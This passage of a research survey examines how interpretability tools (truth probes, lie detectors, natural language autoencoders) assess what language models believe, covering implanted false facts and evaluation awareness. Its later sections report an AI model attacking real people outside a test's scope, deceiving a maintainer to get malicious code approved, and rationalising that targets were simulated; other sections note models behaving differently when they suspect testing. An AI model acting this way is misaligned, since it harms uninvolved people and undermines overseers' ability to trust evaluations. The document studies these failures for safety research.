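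The comparison to an author has a problem, too. Shakespeare had beliefs of his own, which he could act on when he wasn't writing, but it is hard to say what a language model's corresponding beliefs would be. Gurnee and colleagues found that the pretrained model's J-space doesn't favour any particular point of view. If there is no author behind the characters, the Assistant may be the best candidate for a believer.

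Supporters of the opposite view can argue that post-training makes the Assistant's perspective the model's own. The post-trained model assesses a dose of Tylenol before the Assistant's turn. It also seems to mark other characters as fictional, which would make sense if it treated the Assistant as the only nonfictional one. And if Hofweber and colleagues are right, training for truthful answers gives a model's states the standard of correctness that beliefs require.

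But there is a less interesting explanation for the early reactions. A pretrained model needs its activations during the user's message to predict the user's next word, but a post-trained model mostly doesn't, so it can use them to prepare a reply. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason to expect the effect. A model can prepare a character's reply without having become that character, just as an actor can while rehearsing the next line. The lens also finds words that the model is likely to say at some point, so after post-training it will tend to find the words of the one speaker the model has learned to speak for.

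The signs that the model treats role-play as fictional are harder to explain this way, since "disclaimer" didn't appear in any of the transcripts. But they may reflect a narrower habit, because developers train assistants to be careful about role-play, and a model could learn to prepare a disclaimer without having a view of its own to return to. The researchers didn't test whether removing these words from the J-space would make the model lose track of playing a part.

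The emotion study and the J-lens comparison are compatible, because a model could use one set of directions for everyone's states while representing the Assistant's reactions more extensively. The Assistant would then be the model's default point of view, but not its only one. For now, it is safest to say whose belief it is, as in "the Assistant, in this conversation, takes the file to be test code". A developer investigating an incident can use such a statement, provided they check whether the model was playing the Assistant or had drifted into another role.

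Researchers could look for the model's own beliefs by having the Assistant play a character who is wrong about a plain fact, such as a sailor who thinks the Earth is flat. Some internal states should change to match the sailor's view. If another state still represented the Earth as round, and the model still used it to track the ship's actual position, that state would be a much better candidate for the model's own belief.

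## Have researchers found what a model takes to be true?

A model playing a sailor who believes the Earth is flat may still represent the Earth as round. To check whether it does, researchers need to know how the model marks statements as true, if it does so at all. Since 2022, they have found many directions in models' activations that separate true statements from false ones. It has been much harder to show that any of these directions marks what the model itself takes to be true.

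### Training a probe on true and false statements

The most direct method starts from statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia". Researchers run the model on each statement and record the activation h at the final token, by which point the model has read the whole sentence. A linear truth probe then learns a direction w:

probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − μ))

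Here μ is the average activation, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. A simple choice for w is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. If those averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), then w is (2, 0) and μ is (1, 1). A new statement with the activation (1.5, 4) scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 73%.

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe was a small neural network rather than a single direction. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about one subject. But Herrmann and Levinstein found these probes unreliable on negated sentences, so the probes hadn't learned to detect truth in general.

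Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark presented evidence in *The Geometry of Truth* that sufficiently large models do represent truth along a direction. The directions they found also worked on new topics and sentence structures, and they intervened on the activations they probed to check that these affected the output. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that whether a probe fails on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe.

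The results also depend on the layer tested. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on new plain statements and almost exactly backwards on negated ones. A probe that detected whether the city and country go together would produce this pattern, because they do go together in the false statement "Paris is not in France". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of statement. Someone who tested only an early layer would have concluded that the model had no general representation of truth.

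### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers can label only statements whose truth they already know, but they would most like to use probes on statements whose truth they don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

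1. Answer each question both ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activation for each answer. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Use a linear probe to turn the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true.
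4. Adjust the probe to minimize this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
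| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The last row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". For simplicity, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored better.

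Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This misled only one model, UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on that model barely changed, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is some evidence, though from a single model, that the method found something other than the answer the model was about to output.

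Researchers at Google DeepMind objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the method finds whatever contrast is most prominent, which may not be knowledge. Suppose every question comes with an opinion from someone named Alice. A direction for "Alice agrees" gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when she answers yes, and the reverse when she answers no. This direction has zero loss even if Alice is always wrong. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, which is between "Yes" and "No", and that the method assumes the next most prominent difference is truth.

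### Four things a probe might track

A successful truth probe may be tracking the truth, what most people say, what the model will assert, or what the model takes to be true. These usually coincide on ordinary facts, so researchers need cases where what the model takes to be true differs from the other three.

| The probe might track | Cases that separate this from what the model takes to be true |
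|---|---|
| The truth | Statements about which the model is mistaken |
| What most people say | Popular myths that the model has learned are false |
| What the model will assert | Prompts that make the model give wrong answers it could have got right |

Negated sentences help with the second row. Hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Australia, so a probe that classifies this sentence as true isn't just detecting common phrases. It could still be tracking what most people would say if asked.

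Research on how truth directions arise gives another reason for caution. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorized individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a direction, because this helped it predict the text that followed. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models learn a "truthful persona" from writers whose texts share features. On both accounts, a truth direction could start out as information about the kind of text the model is reading, so it might change when the model reads or plays an unreliable speaker.

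### New subjects, new kinds of truth

Truth directions carry over to only some new subjects. Researchers often measure this by the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple facts about cities worked on pairs of facts joined by "and", but did much worse on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on that kind of claim scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain the information. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five.

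The truth directions also depended on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each factual statement, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. The models tested had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This generalization is impressive but not quite what one would want from a probe for belief, because the fictional truths included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which a model shouldn't believe about the real world. The shared direction may mark whether a statement fits the relevant body of facts, real or invented.

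The same probes nearly failed on two other datasets, scoring about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed relevant expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for a dishonest person's statements, so a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, which shows that general directions exist even though training on a single kind of statement doesn't find them.

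However, the model may not use the general directions. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. If that result holds up, the most uniform direction does poorly on the requirement that the model use it.

### A conversation can reverse the reading

The clearest evidence that a truth probe can track what a model is supposed to say comes from Google DeepMind. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B with basic yes-or-no questions about science. After they told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the probes scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

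The probe might have learned to detect which answer the situation called for. The researchers therefore trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, using the real facts as labels for both. These probes worked in both settings but still failed in longer conversations. One was a role play in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probes' readings for questions about chakras reversed over the conversation, while those for general science stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. It got 77.8% of the chakra questions right without the conversation and none right after it, but it still got 95% of the general questions right.

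Replaying a conversation written by another model had the same effect on Gemma. In a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun changed the readings very little, presumably because the model was telling the story instead of playing a part in it.

Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role play better than a change in the model's beliefs. In the flat-earth example, their probes read the sailor's view. The model may still have a separate view of its own, which a better probe might find. But a monitor that stopped a conversation whenever the model represented its own statement as false would miss falsehoods that the model's current character accepts.

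This problem was worse in larger versions of Gemma. The readings hardly shifted in the 4-billion-parameter model, and they shifted somewhat less in the 12-billion one than in the 27-billion one. Contrast-consistent search usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation, and it was unreliable even on unrelated questions.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied role play more broadly. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose views contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested couldn't reliably flag the falsehoods. The probes had particular trouble when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, perhaps because they could then no longer succeed by recognizing the character.

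### Detecting a lie requires knowing a belief

Developers want truth probes mostly to catch lies. By a common definition, someone lies when they make a false statement that they believe to be false. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. To test a lie detector, researchers therefore need examples in which they already know what the model believes.

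The usual solution is to ask the model the same question twice. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes this method in Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This assumes that the instructions change the model's answer without changing its belief.

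Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this assumption can fail. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed its belief about its identity, in which case it wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen. In another test, Gemini played a secret agent reassuring the President about a security breach, and wrote stage directions about its own posture and steady voice. It seemed to be writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing in scenarios of this kind, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

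They also distinguish strategic deception from reflexes. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to respond to her name. Researchers can look for planning by changing the evidence the model has about its listener and seeing whether the deception changes to match.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build better test cases at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models, all based on Alibaba's Qwen, to hide something that still appeared in their written reasoning. One had learned that its user was a woman. It used the feminine "je suis allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. In the more capable of two such pairs of models, the trained assumption about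 gender affected 78% of replies to new questions where it was relevant, which is better evidence of a belief than one repeated answer.

The researchers then tested several lie detectors. The first probe follows a method from the safety organization Apollo Research that compares the model's activations when it is told to be honest with those when it is told to deceive. The second probe reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?" A third detector uses no activations and looks for patterns in the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

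| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, the detectors generally caught prompted lies better in more capable models. They did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell. Apollo's probe still ranked these lies above honest replies about 75% of the time, but the threshold that worked elsewhere no longer separated the two. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

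That last problem is hard to avoid because researchers must detect a test model's real belief before they can prove it is lying, so their examples leave out beliefs that no existing method can find. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help as one part of an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They also found an error in how the code for Apollo's original probe set its threshold. With one false alarm per hundred honest replies, the probe had seemed to catch at least 96% of lies, but the corrected figure was 73.2%.

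### Training false facts into a model

Researchers can get around some of these difficulties by creating the belief themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time. Their most successful method was synthetic document finetuning. For each fact, another language model described a world in which the fact was true and wrote 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained Llama on these, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. For comparison, they put the false fact in a persuasive prompt and tried editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the original fact.

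Researchers gave models false facts, then tested whether a model used the fact in other tasks, whether it kept the fact under pressure, and whether its activations resembled those for real knowledge. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believed this should set the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven and account for it when estimating how much a bakery spends on maintenance. Direct editing mostly failed these tests. Prompting the model and training it on documents both did well, except on the least plausible facts.

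Those two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the false fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test, making a reasoning model think for longer had almost no effect. One such model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F. In that case at least, the model distinguished what people usually say from what it took to be true.

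For the third test, the researchers trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the false facts. In models trained on the documents, and even in prompted models, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the correct version as false, so it was not tracking the truth itself. But the documents had also changed which version most of the relevant training text supported, and a probe that tracked this might have given the same result. Passing the test is also weak evidence of belief, because the prompted models passed it and then abandoned the false facts under pressure.

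A harder test used a smaller model with 20 false facts and 20 additional true ones trained into it. This time the researchers trained probes specifically to distinguish the false facts from true statements, leaving out one fact at a time to test whether the probe would recognize it. The results depended on how plausible the fact was.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did it take hold? | Could a probe tell it from real knowledge? |
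|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Recent event within the training data | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Usually |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Partly, and it was fragile | Usually |

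The result in the first row is weaker than it looks because the untrained model already found many of those events plausible. In the gravity example, which was a partial success, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. On a dispositional account, the model at most partially believed the law.

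A probe that can distinguish an implanted fact from real knowledge doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. Their synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have been detecting the style of the training text.

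When the researchers began each training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the model believed the obvious falsehoods less, but its belief in the others hardly changed. When they instead trained the model on conversations with an instruction to *pretend* the claims were true, and later removed the instruction, the model didn't believe them. The researchers suggest that it had learned the claims as part of a role. This supports the distinction between a character's view and the model's default one, at least for claims learned in training.

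### One model for any false fact

Training on documents requires a new training run for each false fact. In a follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model believe whatever fact appeared inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact in the tag, and tested it on facts it hadn't seen. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

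The new model used the facts in its reasoning almost as readily as models trained on each fact separately, but it gave them up more easily when a user insisted they were wrong. It also did worse on events after its training data ended, because it had no information about them and tended to accept the prompt's claims.

Sutradhar and Roger then used the J-lens to look for words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" while the model discussed a tagged fact. These words were prominent in the original model, but in the new one they were about as weak as when it recalled real facts. This suggests that the new model wasn't internally marking the claim as false, though that doesn't mean it believed the claim. To reduce mentions of the tag further, the researchers added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt, even in its written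 reasoning. They warn that this could have taught the model to hide where a claim came from without making it believe the claim any more strongly.

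## Can researchers tell whether a model believes it is being tested?

Researchers know which belief to look for when they have trained a false fact into a model, but not when they study a model's beliefs about its own situation, such as whether its user is a real person or part of a safety test. Developers need to know whether a model believes it is being tested because that belief can change the test's result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, began to misbehave in safety tests when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector related to being tested.

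Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognizes 90% of a developer's tests, the developer will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if it thought someone could get hurt, so a test may also make it look worse than it would be in real use. Researchers therefore try to distinguish a model's belief that someone is checking its conduct from a belief that nothing it affects is real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

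### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

Developers mostly detect evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. In one run of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced this description of the model's activations: "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

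Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't check such a description directly because the model's true belief is unobservable. They could ask Claude whether the transcript came from a test, but Claude might answer dishonestly or, while answering, notice clues it had missed earlier. An NLA receives only one activation at a time, so they think it is less able to draw new conclusions.

They instead changed conditions that should make the model more or less confident that it was in a test, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed to match. They measured awareness in each transcript as follows:

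1. Choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out its tool calls.
2. Generate an NLA description of the activation at each token.
3. Have a language model judge whether each description refers to a test or benchmark.
4. Count the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions does.

The third step was difficult because a description can mention a task's format without mentioning a test of the model. For questions from GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, the description "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97% of them. A separate grader checked the transcript itself for suspicion.

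### Three manipulations of Claude Opus 4.6

To compare tests with real use, the researchers first applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and several kinds of real traffic, including coding sessions at Anthropic. It flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions, or 4%, which they took as an approximate noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, Claude never voiced any suspicion of being tested.

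The noise floor is uncertain because 2 flagged sessions in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. A reading only slightly above 5% therefore means little. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that the measure can respond to a text's subject. A model could also recognize a benchmark question without believing that it is being tested, since a student could paste the same question into a chat.

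The second manipulation was steering. The researchers took the activations on a prompt saying that the model was being tested and subtracted those on a matched control prompt. They added the resulting vectors at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the length of a typical activation. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards testing raised the NLA reading and steering away lowered it. The six included two sets of exam questions on which Claude never mentioned a test.

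They also reanalysed transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, in which researchers had steered the model away from the idea that it was being tested on nine alignment evaluations. On six of these, hardly any awareness of testing appeared even without steering. On the other three, the NLA reading and the suspicion the model stated both fell steadily as steering got stronger.

For the third manipulation, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA reading stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

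We would expect these results if the NLA reading tracked the model's belief. But the rewriting also removed the exam format, so a measure that responded only to format would fall too. A stricter test would keep the question the same and change only the surrounding information, for example by adding a believable story about a student's homework to one version.

The NLA measure clearly failed only on the blackmail evaluation. This was the only evaluation on which Claude voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the grader that just read the text. One reason is that the researchers described only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If a suspicion shows at 1% of positions, 50 random positions will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). But the small sample can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptions at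 tokens right next to Claude's stated suspicion didn't mention a test either.

### Does steering change only the belief?

The researchers used steering to validate the NLA measure, but steering can be interpreted in more than one way. A vector made from a prompt about testing may contain the topic of testing as well as any belief about the model's situation. If the NLA reads activations that already include the added vector, its descriptions may mention testing for that reason alone. The decline in Claude's stated suspicion shows that the vectors affected more than the NLA. But they might have made Claude less likely to talk about tests without changing what it believed.

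The same problem affects conclusions about behaviour. Nanda and colleagues noted that the vector subtracted to get the Sonnet 4.5 result might also have contained concepts related to misalignment. Prompts about testing may also differ from ordinary ones in how formal or cautious they are.

Researchers could check this by applying the same vector in situations that the model already seems to take as real. If the vector works only by removing suspicion, it should have little effect there. If the model still misbehaves more, the vector must be changing something else. Researchers could also compare steering with making the prompts more realistic. The two methods have different side effects, so we could be more confident that belief was responsible if both changed behaviour in the same way.

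J-lens readings are similarly ambiguous. Words like "fake" and "fictional" might show that a model considers a scenario staged, but they also appeared when Claude was about to fabricate something or was playing a character. If removing such words from the J-space made a model behave worse in a test, they must have been affecting its behavior, but that result doesn't show whether the model considered the whole situation staged or just one document in it.

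### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) encountered a model that treated real people as part of a test. UK AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

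In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used deception to win approval for the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute did not yet know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

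Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so an obvious explanation for the attack was that it thought they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. If the attack depended on that belief, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the model's earlier context with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some trials they let the model continue its task but simulated the responses to its actions so that it could do no harm. In others they asked it about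 the maintainer.

When the researchers added about four statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But it continued the attack in every trial, even when they added all 16 statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

This is good evidence that the attack didn't depend on a belief that the maintainer was simulated. It is weaker evidence that Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was real while it was attacking, because the question may have made it consider evidence that it had ignored during the task. On a dispositional account of belief, there may be no simple answer to whether it believed this, since the model was inclined to say one thing and act as though another were true.

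The model may also have had no view about whether its target was real during much of an attack, perhaps because it never considered the question. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the transcripts containing an attack included any written reasoning about real-world harm. However, a model may have considered whether the target was real without writing anything down.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers have such files. It sometimes cited the year, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although Mythos 5 came out in June of that year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

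Random mistakes should sometimes have pointed the other way, so Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue with its task. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's answers and written reasoning, and that it is unclear how to verify either.

### Internal evidence from a similar case

Anthropic looked at activations when it investigated a separate incident involving Mythos 5. The model was doing a cybersecurity exercise for Anthropic and had been told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. It attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have believed this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

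The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding transcript, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. So the model could recognize that the evidence was real, but something about the context stopped it from doing so or from writing it down.

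The researchers looked for unspoken doubts using NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), which compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real. The T-lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

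Anthropic says this evidence only "weakly" suggests that the model's statements didn't reflect its internal state. That caution seems right, because NLAs often produce made-up details and the T-lens difference is small. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a real payment page had loaded, which could mean only that the page worked. To interpret the 19%, we would want to know how often the same signal appears when the environment is actually simulated.

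The NLA's descriptions also suggested rationalization in 103 of the model's 2,430 answers claiming that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. Some described the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was arguing in those answers that it could continue, so the NLA may just have been describing the text.

The researchers learned more from changing the evidence and running the model again. When they strengthened the signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful step stayed at about 45%. When a line of output included an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated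 alternative.

Mythos 5 could therefore act on information that its target was real, but only when that information was unmistakable. The information may also have needed to be recent. When the researchers reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. This might partly explain why the model ignored the statements UK AISI added to its summary, which also came before its later actions.

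### Did newer models improve or notice the test?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside the scope of its task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target.

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
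| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognized the test. Adding more alignment training did reduce biased reasoning on a separate evaluation that Anthropic had kept out of training. This makes better training a plausible cause, but doesn't show how much of the difference between these models it explains.

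GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have behaved better if it had thought it could hurt someone. Even so, the attacks were outside the scope of its task.

Researchers also get different answers depending on how they measure awareness. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. It may have suspected a test during the task without writing it down, or worked out the purpose only when asked. An NLA could help distinguish these possibilities if its readings from before the question were reliable enough.

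### Relative and calibrated readings

A calibrated measure would tell researchers how confident a model is. If it gave a reading of 20%, the model would think there was a 20% chance that it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim this for their NLA measure, which gives the percentage of transcripts with at least one suspicious description among 50. That percentage depends heavily on how many positions they sample:

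chance of flagging a transcript = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of positions at which a description would mention a test, and n is the number of positions sampled. For simplicity, the formula treats the positions as independent.

| Share of positions that mention a test | Flagged with 50 positions | Flagged with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% |

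Sampling twice as many positions could raise a reading from 39% to 63% without any change in the model. The researchers therefore recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions. Even then, the comparison is fair only if the responses are otherwise similar, because a suspicion that appears briefly in a long response is easier to miss than one that recurs throughout a short one.

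To calibrate the measure, researchers would need cases where they already knew how confident the model was that it was being tested. They could tell it that 30%, 60% or 90% of conversations like this one are tests, and compare the results. But the model might not believe them, and the NLA might just repeat the number from the prompt. Researchers also can't assume that models never suspect a test in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real.

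A developer can still compare readings from two versions of a test and choose the one that seems more realistic to the model. But a low reading doesn't establish that the model mistook the test for a real situation, because the measure also missed suspicions that Claude stated in the blackmail evaluation.
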